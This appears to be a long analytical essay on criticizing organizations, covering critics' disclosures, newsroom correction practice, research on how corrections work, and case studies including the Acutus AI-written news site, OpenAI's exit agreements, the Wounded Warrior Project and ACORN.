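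The foundation also worded its summary more strongly than its evidence allowed. The summary says that one AI researcher "once advocated for special censorship measures against Donald Trump". The article describes the researcher's document, a 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board, as a set of alternatives to simply restoring or banning Trump's account. These alternatives included a seven-day delay before posts appeared and limits on how often he could post. Facebook had suspended Trump at the time, so some of these measures would have been looser than the existing restriction. To its credit, the foundation linked to the submission, so readers can compare it with the summary.

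### A news site without reporters

Tarbell's donors were public, and the argument was about where to mention them. In April 2026 Johnston accused a news site called The Wire by Acutus of concealing its authors and backers. Calvin had received an interview request from an Acutus reporter, "Michael Chen", who would accept only written answers and whom Johnston could not trace. Johnston's evidence, presented in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, leads from the site's own code to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state regulation of AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

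| Claim | Johnston's evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | A detector classed 69% of 94 articles as fully AI-written and 28% as partly so; the site's public code included a "Generate Story Draft" button | Strong, because anyone could inspect the code |
| Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm, ran the site | Its president wrote or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to Acutus; an article quoted him without disclosing a connection; coverage matched the interests of several Novus clients | Suggestive, but an outside contributor might leave similar traces |
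| Leading the Future funded it | Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that firm's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future | Weak on its own, since there is no record of a payment |

In the text, Johnston wrote only that the super PAC "may be using" Acutus, "if I'm right", but the headline made the stronger claim that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it". Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun". By August, about four months after Johnston's piece, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) was describing the site without a hedge as "backed by massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms", although it also reported the denials and said they might be true.

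The super PAC Leading the Future said that it had not known of Acutus until the article appeared, that a vendor seemed to have used the platform "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. A journalist writing a book critical of the AI industry quoted this statement in the newsletter Obsolete and doubted it. The statement confirms much of what Johnston suspected, because Leading the Future admits in it that a firm working for the super PAC had used the site. It leaves open whether the super PAC knew and whether its money paid for any of the articles. Johnston's article doesn't mention asking anyone for comment. If he had asked about the vendor before publishing, he might have been able to report the strongest evidence for the connection together with the super PAC's denial that it knew.

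The phrase "OpenAI's super PAC" is also disputed. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had not donated to any super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supported the group in a personal capacity. Brockman gave $25 million. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set the group up but says he is not involved in its daily decisions. Obsolete reported that the head of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, had referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI denied. The reporter worked for Transformer, so Tarbell's donors are relevant here too. Nobody disputes the longer description "a super PAC funded largely by OpenAI's president and investors".

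Obsolete also described a report by Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz that connected Build American AI to two X accounts. One mocked people who worry about AI, while the other claimed to be one of them and posted violent imagery, including an assault rifle. If the allegation is correct, the second account is more damaging, because its posts could make genuine critics look dangerous. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI and had given it no funding or other support.

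The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to Public First, a network that supports tighter regulation and rivals the super PAC Leading the Future. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Money from AI companies or their executives therefore supports both sides of the regulation debate. Campaign finance records reveal some of this money, but disclosing donors doesn't always show where it goes next. Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized The Intercept's findings. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

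Johnston had a personal stake in the Acutus story. He told readers that an anonymous account linked to the same political operation had been attacking him, but not that OpenAI had subpoenaed both him and Encode, the group that gave him the tip. A reader who admired the investigation complained that Model Republic, the Midas Project publication that carried it, named no author on its "about" page and did not say who funded the publication. These omissions matter more for the claim about who paid for Acutus, where readers had to rely on Johnston's judgment, than for the evidence from the Acutus site's code, which is no less convincing because of them. Two sentences of disclosure at the top of the article would have resolved the problem.

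## Corrections after publication

Johnston could still have added those two sentences after publication, much as NBC added its disclosure to the subpoena story. Changing a web page takes seconds, but it is much harder to reach the people who read the earlier version and tell them what was wrong. Newsrooms have a procedure for this, and critics can copy most of it.

### From complaint to correction

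The procedure usually starts with a message from a reader or the subject. Under *Best Practices*, from New York University's Ethics and Journalism project, reporters should tell an editor as soon as anyone raises a possible error, then check whether there was one. If the statement was accurate, they should tell the person who complained and leave it unchanged, even under pressure. An unpaid critic has no editor but can ask a friend who didn't work on the post to compare the complaint with the original evidence.

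According to the American Press Institute, the San Francisco Chronicle considers it unprofessional for staff to ignore a possible error they know about, and The New York Times praises writers who volunteer corrections to their own work.

If there was a mistake, the editor chooses a remedy.

| Problem | Remedy | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| A typing slip that affects no fact | Edit | Nothing |
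| A wrong fact, including a misspelled name | Correction | A dated note saying what was wrong |
| Accurate text that lacked context or a disclosure | Editor's note or clarification | A note supplying what was missing |
| A central claim that no longer stands up | Retraction | A notice withdrawing the article |

*Issuing Corrections*, from the American public broadcaster PBS, allows the label "clarification" for oversights such as missing context, but forbids staff to use it as a euphemism for a correction. Editors can be tempted to do so because it sounds less embarrassing. Pace's phrase about illegal drugs called for a clarification because it seems to have been accurate but misled many readers.

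Print newspapers often ran a box listing the mistakes in the previous day's paper. Online, as the Concord Monitor (2025) explained, an outlet can attach a note to the top or bottom of the story. Under a policy that Poynter (2016) published, the note goes at the top if the error affects the headline, the opening or a central claim. The note explains what was wrong, how the mistake happened, how the newsroom learned of it and when it made the change, and includes an apology.

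The worst option is to rewrite the story without telling readers. The Online News Association notes that The New York Times drew criticism for doing this to a prominent breaking story. Margaret Sullivan, then the paper's public editor, thought readers deserved to know when a story had changed substantially.

Many newsrooms keep a public log of corrections so readers can see how often the newsroom makes them and whether it follows its own policy. One expert interviewed for the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* thought having a policy and ignoring it was worse than having none.

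### How many errors newspapers correct

Newspapers correct very few of their errors. In the best-known study, led by Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, researchers collected 3,600 local stories from ten American dailies and asked one person with firsthand knowledge of each story to check it. About 69% replied, Slate reported, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those they checked. The newspapers had corrected 23 of the 1,220, or just under 2%. No paper corrected more than 4.2%.

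Maier's account in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* suggests that editors usually don't know about mistakes and so cannot correct them. Only about one in ten of the people who found an error told the newspaper. Some of the rest thought that reporting it would do little good, while others feared reprisals. People complained about 130 stories, but the newspapers corrected only four.

Maier assumed that the people checking the stories were right, and most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) acknowledged that reporters often disagree with their sources about what counts as an error. The two most common complaints in its American and Swiss data were misquotations and inaccurate headlines, which a reporter might well dispute. Still, even if three quarters of the 130 complaints were mistaken, the newspapers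 would have corrected only about one in eight of the valid ones.

A long list of corrections may be a good sign. After NPR, the American radio network, adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years, according to Maier. The policy presumably accounts for most of that increase. Similarly, a forum critic with a long edit log is not necessarily less accurate than one with no log.

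Nobody seems to have done a similar audit of forum critiques. It would be fairly easy to ask the subjects of 50 posts to list the factual errors, then have an independent reviewer check the lists against documents.

### What readers go on believing

Even readers who see a correction may keep relying on the original claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that a warehouse fire started near some cans of paint, and later read that there was no paint. Many still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke.

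Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not quite eliminate the influence of the false claim, leaving a small average correlation of 0.05. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse after a delay or when people had encountered the claim repeatedly.

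Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work. In a 2023 meta-analysis of science misinformation, Chan and Albarracín could not distinguish the average effect of corrections from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected to calculating such averages at all, because they almost always include badly designed studies. Even a sound average across scientific topics would be a poor guide to what happens after a false accusation against a director.

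Experiments on false claims about people are more relevant, and their results are fairly encouraging. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 participants each. Participants read statements about a man called John, one of which accused him of something bad. The researchers then retracted the accusation for some participants. Retracted claims that John was having an affair or had cut down his neighbors' tree left no clear sign of lasting damage to his reputation. When the retracted claim was that he had kicked his dog in the head, about a fifth of the damage to his likability remained. The combined results were inconclusive, and a small lasting effect is quite possible.

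John was a stranger, and the task took about eight minutes. Mickelberg and colleagues noted that studies that did find lasting damage had often used someone participants might already stereotype, such as a politician from the opposing party. A forum reader who already thinks AI companies are dishonest may be more like those participants.

The wording of a correction also matters. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) compared corrections that repeated a headline's false detail and labeled it false, corrections that gave only the true detail, and corrections that did both. Corrections with both details reduced belief in the false headlines most lastingly, after a week among 351 people and after a month among 369 others. They also made people more likely to remember that a headline had been corrected, and people who forgot the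 correction mostly went back to believing the headline.

This is decent evidence for stating both the old claim and the new one in a correction, although participants saw the two-part corrections for 16 seconds and the others for eight. The extra time may explain some of the difference.

The effect of a correction also fades over time. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) followed 6,983 people in two experiments. According to a summary in Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), most of a fact-check's effect disappeared within two weeks, but reminders made it last longer. A critic who writes about the same organization again should therefore mention the earlier correction, even if most readers have already seen it.

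### What admitting an error costs

Critics may keep quiet about their errors because they expect to lose readers' trust. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee et al., 2023) tested this expectation with 2,862 Americans. Everyone saw a mock Twitter feed with a post by CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, about a Canadian who had supposedly become an ISIS executioner. Some then saw CBC retract the story, some saw an outsider question its source, some saw both, and some saw neither.

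Of the people who saw neither the retraction nor the outsider's question, 63% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw the question and 19% of those who saw the retraction. Trust in CBC fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale after the retraction and by 0.06 after the question. Seeing both messages corrected people's beliefs somewhat less well than seeing the retraction alone, and lowered trust slightly more.

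The comparison favors the retraction, because CBC admitted its reporting had fallen short, while the outsider only asked why anyone had relied on such a source. A subject who posts a bank statement would probably persuade more readers than that question would. But the gap is large, which suggests a subject should try hard to get the critic to correct the post before relying on a public rebuttal.

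Other studies disagree about whether corrections reduce trust. *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it* reports two experiments in which listeners relied less on a claim after a news source corrected itself, but trusted the source as much as before. *Explain Yourself* (de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn, 2026), a study with 178 participants, found that corrections made an author seem less expert, but that explaining why corrections matter increased trust in the author and the article. A critic could link each correction to a short corrections policy, as the journalism project Trusting News recommends.

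An uncorrected error may also hurt other critics. *Is trust a zero-sum game?* (Dawson, Bista and Wilson, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,951 people. A source's serious mistake reduced trust in that source without increasing trust in its competitors, and in several cases it reduced trust in all the sources.

Publishing a correction seems to reduce trust in the critic only slightly or not at all, and it can make readers' beliefs much more accurate. But most of the benefit goes to readers and the criticized organization, while the downsides fall on the critic, which may help explain why corrections are so rare.

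### Correcting a forum post

Normally only the author can edit a forum post, so the subject of a critique who has proof of an error may have to post it in a comment below a hundred others. Few readers return to see a late rebuttal like Nonlinear's, or edit logs like Pace's and Omega's. The first version also remains in email digests, screenshots and podcast recordings, even if the author corrects the post.

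A critic can deal with part of this problem on the day a serious challenge arrives by adding a dated line at the top of the critique, with a link to the challenge and an expected date for an answer. The line commits the critic to checking the disputed claim without conceding that the claim is wrong.

Suppose a critic posts that Larkfield, an invented AI safety nonprofit, spent only 31% of its $2 million budget on research in 2025. The critic advises donors to stop giving, saying that most of their money goes to overhead, and adds that Larkfield has published nothing for over a year. A week later, Larkfield's finance manager points out that the critic counted $620,000 in research salaries but missed $860,000 in payments to outside researchers. The correct figure is $1.48 million, or 74%.

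The weak edit changes "31%" to "74%" in the fourth paragraph and adds this at the bottom:

> Edit: fixed some numbers, thanks to a commenter.

A reader who remembers the original figure would not learn that it was wrong, and the advice to donors is still there with nothing to support it. A full correction goes at the top:

> Correction, March 12, 2026: I originally wrote that Larkfield spent 31% of its 2025 budget on research. The correct figure is 74%, or $1.48 million of $2 million. I counted research salaries but missed $860,000 in payments to outside researchers, which appear on a separate page of the accounts. Larkfield told me about the error on March 10. I also withdraw my advice that donors stop giving, because I based it on the false claim that most of their money went on overhead. My complaint that Larkfield has published nothing since January 2025 still stands. I apologize to Larkfield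 and to readers. I have posted this note as a comment and sent it to the newsletter and the podcast that featured the post. I ask anyone who shared the 31% figure to share this correction in the same place.

The critic should also strike through the old figure, put the new one beside it, and change the title if it relied on the error. Explaining the cause of the error lets readers judge whether the same mistake might affect other figures in the post. Experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues suggest that repeating the old figure helps, though Larkfield might object to seeing "31%" again.

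Repeating the original claim in a correction is less appropriate when it was a personal accusation. If a critic wrongly reported that an employee had an addiction, the correction can say only that an earlier version contained a false statement about the employee's health. The critic should also delete the original sentence. In other cases, deletion is usually a mistake, because people who follow an old link find an empty page and cannot tell whether the author withdrew the claim or just no longer wanted to argue about it.

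Notifying people who shared the post probably matters more than polishing the note. Suppose 2,000 people read the Larkfield post and believed the figure at the rates in the CBC experiment. Without a correction, 63% would believe it. If 200 of them return and see the note, that falls only to about 59%. If the newsletter and the podcast help the correction reach 1,000 of them, it falls to about 41%. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) describes research which found that corrections on social media work best when they come from friends, so the people who first shared the post are also the right ones to ask to pass on the correction.

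### Replies and mistakes pages

Organizations can reduce the damage from a false claim by answering it. *Countering Corporate Misinformation* combines 13 studies with 5,650 participants and reports that organizations' responses reduced belief in false claims by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect is useful but modest, so Larkfield should start by privately sending the critic a short message with the page of accounts they missed. If the critic does nothing for a few days, Larkfield can post the same page publicly.

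Organizations sometimes overreach when they reply to critics. Larkfield might announce that the critic had "admitted the post was false", although the complaint about publications was accurate. It might demand that the critic delete the whole post, or dispute dozens of sentences at once, as Nonlinear did, so that readers cannot find the one serious error. An organization is more convincing when it answers the most damaging claims first, quotes them exactly, separates those it can disprove from those it merely disagrees with, and concedes whatever is true. Larkfield could admit that it has published nothing for over a year and explain why.

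A few organizations disclose their own errors without waiting for a critic to point them out. GiveWell has long kept a public page of its mistakes. One of the best-known entries describes how, in GiveWell's first year, its founders promoted it on websites without disclosing their connection to it. The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps a similar page.

Pages where organizations list their own mistakes give donors information that outsiders could rarely get, and they let critics check whether an organization has already acknowledged a problem. But the organization decides what to include, and people who relied on a faulty report may never visit the page, so the report itself also needs a correction. Critics should be careful about using such a page as evidence of incompetence, since that gives other organizations a good reason not to start one.

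## What critiques have achieved and what weak claims have cost

An organization may lose donors or dismiss staff before a critic corrects a mistake. An accurate critique can do a lot of good just as quickly, for instance by getting people released from an unfair contract. Officials have checked hardly any critiques of AI safety organizations, so much of the evidence about these harms and benefits has to come from cases where auditors and government investigators later checked claims made about charities.

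### OpenAI's exit agreements

In AI, the best-documented success is Vox's reporting on OpenAI. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars.

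Sam Altman responded the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", Business Insider reported. He apologized and said he had not known about the threat to take back equity but should have. Jason Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, according to a message the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox. Kwon took the blame for the delay.

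Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published a second story based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones. One was a letter, signed by Kwon, telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days. Altman himself had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity, and those documents gave OpenAI very broad power to take it back.

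The documents show what the clauses said, but they are weaker evidence of what Altman knew, since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Vox's milder claim that the signatures complicated the company's apologies fits the evidence better.

OpenAI backed down within days. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the old one, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. It also wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. If no equity was ever canceled, the clause did harm only by making people afraid of losing it, and the company could end most of that harm with a letter.

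In June 2024 a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI of recklessness and of using the agreements to silence them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered their complaint. In July whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the agreements. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a court to accept a brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring, which would have been much riskier to sign under the old terms. Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill that year to protect people who report dangers at AI companies, and California included similar protection in SB 53.

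Vox deserves most of the credit for the contract changes, because OpenAI made them within a week and addressed exactly what Vox had reported. Its influence on the laws is harder to establish, because California legislators had included whistleblower protections in an earlier AI bill months before Piper's story.

The accusation was also unusually safe to publish. If it had been false, OpenAI could have disproved it in an afternoon by releasing its standard form. The obvious remedy was to let former employees speak, which would have done almost no harm to an innocent company.

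### The Guardian's article about Lightcone

A month later Lightcone, which had investigated Nonlinear, was itself criticized. On June 16, 2024, the Guardian published an article headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". According to Quillette (2024), a hostile reply by someone who attended the event in question, the Guardian alleged that Lightcone had used Bankman-Fried's money to buy Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley. Lighthaven had then hosted Manifest, a conference run by the prediction-market company Manifold, and the Guardian said some guests there had racist or eugenicist connections.

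The claim about money came from a complaint that the bankrupt exchange's lawyers had filed against Lightcone, which denied the allegations. One EA Forum commenter thought the newspaper was still entitled to report them, since a serious law firm had made them in a case of public importance, and reporters do not have to audit a nonprofit's books before describing a lawsuit. The commenter added that nobody disputed that at least one payment from an FTX source was connected to the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven.

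The article established that FTX wanted the money back and had some financial connection to the venue, but not that FTX money had paid for the purchase, because a complaint gives only one side's account. The headline also treated Lightcone, which owned the venue, and the guests at another organization's event as one group. "FTX's lawyers say Lightcone must return $5 million" would have been accurate and newsworthy.

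Supporters of the conference complained of many factual errors in the article, and the Guardian corrected at least one. Another forum user agreed that the reporters had got a lot of basic things wrong, and was also frustrated that people in the community talked about almost nothing else. Hardly anyone discussed the allegation that the conference had welcomed people with ties to racist groups, which nobody had rebutted and which this user considered serious. The errors had given readers a reason to ignore it.

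It's hard to say what the article cost Lightcone. FTX's demand would have frightened some donors even if no newspaper had mentioned it, and nobody has published figures that separate the two effects.

### The Wounded Warrior Project

In January 2016, within a day of each other, CBS News and The New York Times published investigations of the Wounded Warrior Project, a large charity for American veterans injured since 2001. CBS News had spoken to more than 40 former employees, and reported that the charity spent 60% of its money on veterans while some other charities spent over 90%. Eighteen former employees told the Times that the charity had fired them for minor missteps or perceived insubordination, according to NonProfit PRO's *Independent, 79-Page Report Rips Media, Board in Wounded Warrior Project Controversy*.

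The charity demanded an apology and a retraction. In an open letter quoted by The Washington Times (2016), it said CBS had set aside information the charity supplied before the broadcast and relied on "a handful of former, disgruntled employees". Its board hired lawyers and forensic accountants to conduct a review, which it did not publish. In March the board announced that some of the allegations were inaccurate and, in the same statement, that the chief executive and the chief operating officer were no longer with the organization.

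Doug White, a former director of Columbia University's graduate program in fundraising management, then checked the claims one at a time, without pay. In *The First Casualty*, White (2016) concluded that many were wrong or misleading and that both news organizations owed the charity an apology. His report is useful on particular figures but strongly partisan. He dismissed the former employees' complaints as "uninformed whining", and when the board said that "certain" allegations were inaccurate, he inferred that nearly all the important ones were.

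Senator Grassley, who had long investigated charities, reached a less favorable conclusion in May 2017. The NonProfit Times reported that his memo came with nearly 500 pages of documents, including the board's unpublished review. The table compares the main claims with what these reviews found.

| Claim in January 2016 | Later findings | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| A staff conference in Colorado cost about $3 million | The board and White both put the cost at $970,000 | Probably about three times too high |
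| Spending on conferences and meetings reached $26 million in 2014 | The board accepted the total but said 94% of it went on services for veterans | Correct total, disputed meaning |
| The charity spent 60% of its money on veterans, not the 80% it advertised | Grassley calculated 68% | Right to doubt the 80%, but possibly too low |
| It spent lavishly on staff travel and events | Grassley found excessive spending on both, but thought executives' pay reasonable | Largely upheld |
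| Donors' money paid for heavy drinking | White found two drinks on the charity's cards at its 2014 and 2015 staff conferences; the main whistleblower stands by his account | Unresolved |

The board's 94% deserves some suspicion because, as WGBH (2016) pointed out, the board gave no details to support it. The argument over 60%, 68% and 80% is mostly about definitions. If a charity sends a mailing that describes veterans' injuries and then asks for a donation, accounting rules allow it to count part of the cost as public education, which is a program, and the rest as fundraising. Some watchdogs count the whole mailing as fundraising. The Wounded Warrior Project's figure also included advertising time that broadcasters had donated.

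Grassley accepted that this was legal but called the resulting percentage misleading. He also objected to $65.4 million that the charity had counted as program spending when it had only moved the money into a trust for veterans' future care. White replied that Grassley had misunderstood the accounting rules. Both could be right, since a figure can follow the rules and still mislead a donor who thinks "programs" means help for veterans. A critic who compares two charities' percentages has to make sure the same person calculated both the same way.

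Donations fell 43%, from $373 million in 2015 to $211 million in 2017, then rose to $246 million in 2018, according to *After Public Crisis and Fall from Grace* (2019). The new chief executive cut the cost of all-staff meetings from $987,000 in 2016 to $110,000 in 2019. The charity hired more mental health professionals and bought fewer tickets to sporting and social events. The rating group CharityWatch calculated that the share of spending on programs rose from about 54% in 2016 to 64% in 2018. Erick Millette, the best-known whistleblower, said the changes had restored his faith in the charity. The new chief executive still thought much of the reporting had been wrong.

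It isn't clear how much of the drop in donations the reporters caused. White blamed the board, which said nothing for weeks and then dismissed the two leaders while declaring several of the allegations false. He thought donors lost confidence only after that. The charity also cut its television and online advertising sharply, which would probably have reduced donations anyway.

White later put the lost revenue at over $600 million in three years, which seems to assume that the charity would have kept growing. Measured against 2015 donations, the shortfall would be roughly $380 million: about $95 million in 2016 (the midpoint of the charity's own estimate), then $162 million and $127 million in the next two years.

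The effect on veterans depends largely on where that money went instead. If donors gave 60% of it to other veterans' charities that used it equally well, the net loss is about $150 million, of which the Wounded Warrior Project would have spent around $80 million on programs at CharityWatch's 2016 rate. Spending 64% of $246 million on programs instead of 54% adds about $25 million a year to program spending. If the reports caused both the whole loss and the whole improvement, the added spending would make up for the loss a little over three years after 2018, provided the improvement lasted. If the donors kept their money, it would take more than eight years. These are very rough figures, but they suggest that even a largely accurate exposé can be expensive for the people a charity serves, so it matters that critics get the size of the problem right.

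### The ACORN videos

Unlike the Wounded Warrior Project, the Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now (ACORN) did not survive. It campaigned on housing, wages and voter registration for low-income Americans, and in 2008 it had over 1,300 employees. In September 2009 a new conservative website released hidden-camera videos by two activists, James O'Keefe and Hannah Giles. They had visited ACORN offices pretending to be setting up a prostitution business that would use underage girls, and some employees appeared willing to help.

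The Census Bureau ended its work with ACORN the day after the first video was released. The Senate voted to exclude ACORN from federal funding four days after the release, and the House did the same after seven. ACORN closed on April 1, 2010.

On the same day, California's attorney general published the California Department of Justice's *Report of the Attorney General on the Activities of ACORN in California* (2010), which describes large differences between the released videos and the unedited recordings. His office had obtained the recordings by promising not to prosecute O'Keefe and Giles for making them. O'Keefe had added scenes of himself dressed as a pimp, but ACORN's staff said that he visited them in a shirt and tie, and he never told them he was a pimp. From the Los Angeles video, he cut an employee's statements that ACORN could not help. In San Bernardino, an employee claimed to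 have killed her former husband. She says she was playing along with a joke, and police found both of her former husbands alive.

An employee near San Diego suffered one of the worst injustices. Straight after the visit, he left a message for his cousin, a police detective. The message mentioned only "crazy people", but nine days later he told the detective about the supposed plan to smuggle girls across the border. O'Keefe released the video three weeks after that, and ACORN fired the employee the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservative activist pays $100,000 to former ACORN worker* reported that O'Keefe eventually paid him $100,000 to settle a lawsuit. If O'Keefe had asked the employee for a reply before publication, or ACORN had asked for one before firing him, he could have given them the detective's name.

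Investigators did not clear ACORN, however. The California report found that employees there had behaved very inappropriately but had not broken criminal law, and it called ACORN in California disorganized and very poorly managed. Employees elsewhere had done worse, particularly in Baltimore, where two suggested ways to hide the profits from the tax authorities. Scott Harshbarger, a former Massachusetts attorney general whom ACORN had hired to examine it, also found bad management but no crime by employees in the videos. Salon (2009) said his findings showed that the media had blown the story out of proportion.

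O'Keefe had written that ACORN received "billions in tax money". Government auditors found a little over $48 million in federal funding for ACORN and possibly related organizations over five years. GAO's *ACORN* (2011) also reviewed 22 investigations and cases involving these groups. Most had ended without prosecution, although eight people had pleaded guilty to voter registration fraud. Audits by several agencies had found poor records of how the groups spent their grants.

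Mediaite's *Too Little, Too Late?* reports that the New York Times repeated the false detail about the costume in three articles and corrected it about six months after the first. By then ACORN had announced that it was closing. As quoted in National Review, the newspaper's public editor admitted having been wrong to defend the original wording, but also thought ACORN's supporters were wrong to expect the whole story to collapse over what O'Keefe had worn. As with the Guardian's article, the error gave ACORN's defenders something easier to argue about than the main allegation.

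Federal money made up only about a tenth of ACORN's $25 million annual budget, so losing it would not by itself have closed the organization, but private foundations also withdrew most of their funding. ACORN argued in court that Congress had made this worse by banning grants to its "allied organizations", a phrase so vague that banks and universities became afraid to work with it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACORN v. United States*, ACORN said it had to lay off up to 85% of its staff. A judge ruled that Congress had unconstitutionally punished ACORN without a trial, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in August 2010, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

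In July 2008, before the videos, the Times revealed that the brother of ACORN's founder had embezzled close to $1 million in 1999 and 2000, and that ACORN's executives had hidden this from most of the board. The brother left, the founder stepped down as chief organizer, and the unit that handled ACORN's money introduced controls against embezzlement. ACORN kept operating. The Times story concerned a definite wrong by a named person, and the remedy was fairly obvious. The videos, by contrast, implied that the whole organization was corrupt, which left funders with little to ask for except its closure. The embezzlement scandal probably also made the videos more damaging, since funders already had reason to doubt ACORN's management.

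### What scandals and ratings do to donations

Studies of larger numbers of charities suggest that the Wounded Warrior Project's losses were not unusual. One economist used cases of wrongdoing by top nonprofit managers between 1995 and 2002 to estimate that annual donations fell by 42% after a newspaper reported embezzlement. The cost of raising each dollar also rose by nearly five cents. Susan G. Komen, an American breast cancer charity, shrank by a similar proportion, from nearly $350 million in 2011 to $198 million in 2015 (McCambridge 2018), after it announced in 2012 that it would stop funding Planned Parenthood. The decision itself must have driven away many of the donors Komen lost, since no investigative reporter had to expose it.

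Separating the effect of publicity from the effect of misconduct requires comparing charities that did similar things but got different amounts of attention. *Spreading the News* comes fairly close to this comparison. American charities must disclose significant thefts and other diversions of assets in their tax filings, but newspapers report only some of them. Donations fell after a diversion, and fell further when the news covered it. The size of the loss and the quality of the charity's disclosure affected donors only when there was news coverage. Donors were more forgiving of charities that recovered more of the money and improved their governance. Reporters presumably pick the more shocking cases, so the misconduct itself may explain some of the extra fall.

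Charity ratings allow a cleaner test. Charity Navigator used to convert a numerical score into stars, so two charities with almost the same score could receive different ratings. A 2016 study by Barış Yörük compared charities just above and just below the cutoffs between star ratings. An extra star raised donations to small charities by about 20%, but had no clear effect across charities as a whole. Donors may rely on ratings only for charities they don't already know. Most AI safety nonprofits are little known, but their main funders do their own research and probably pay little attention to stars.

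Similar organizations can suffer too. A study of 3,413 charities from 1993 to 2008 found that donations to a rated charity rose and fell with the published ratings of others doing the same kind of work in the same region. This was apparently because charities changed their fundraising in response to the ratings, rather than because donors reacted to them. The study covered routine ratings, so it provides little evidence about how far the effects of a scandal spread.

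In a 2020 poll by the donor group Give.org, more than a fifth of donors said they had stopped giving to a charity after hearing of sexual harassment there, and another 17% said they had given less. *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2020) reports that nearly 39% of these donors had not given the money to a similar charity with a better reputation. By that count, about one donor in seven withheld money from the cause. People don't remember their own giving very reliably, but if the figure is even half right, an exposé of one organization can reduce the money available to others that did nothing wrong.

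Nonprofits may also lose more trust than companies for the same behavior. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, people read about an organization that had committed fraud, exploited women or treated workers unethically. Trust fell further when the researchers described the organization as a nonprofit, apparently because people had expected better of it. If this holds in AI, the same accusation would reduce trust in a research nonprofit more than in an AI company.

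Voluntarily disclosing a scandal may not help an organization much. In one experiment, it did not effectively reduce the damage to people's willingness to donate. *Spreading the News* is consistent with this, since it found that charities did better if they recovered money and improved their governance. Donors may care more about what an organization has fixed than about who announced the problem.

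### What these cases cannot show

Famous cases are a poor guide to critiques in general. People remember Vox's story because OpenAI backed down, and the ACORN videos because ACORN closed. If the famous cases were the five most dramatic of 200 published critiques, the other 195 might have produced small improvements, small injustices or nothing at all. Many well-documented stories produce only a statement from the press office, so Vox's story doesn't show that documents will generally force a company to change.

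Silence also harms people, though studies of scandals seldom include them. OpenAI's clause was in place for about five years before Vox described it, and everyone who left in that period had to consider it. ACORN's executives kept the embezzlement quiet for eight years while the man responsible still worked there. In both cases, people inside the organization knew enough to warn others. Any estimate of the value of criticism should include the harm done before publication, but a study that starts on the day of a news report leaves it out. Such a study also leaves out false accusations that a careful critic decided not to publish, which count in favor of caution.

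Even in the cases that researchers can study, the effects of a critique are usually hard to separate from the effects of the conduct it describes. Donors who left the Wounded Warrior Project may have objected to its travel bills, to the way CBS described them, or to the sudden dismissal of its leaders. Nonlinear was losing invitations to speak before Pace published, so his post can't have caused all of its later troubles. Reforms are also hard to attribute to a critique, because an organization that makes changes after a scandal may have been planning them anyway.

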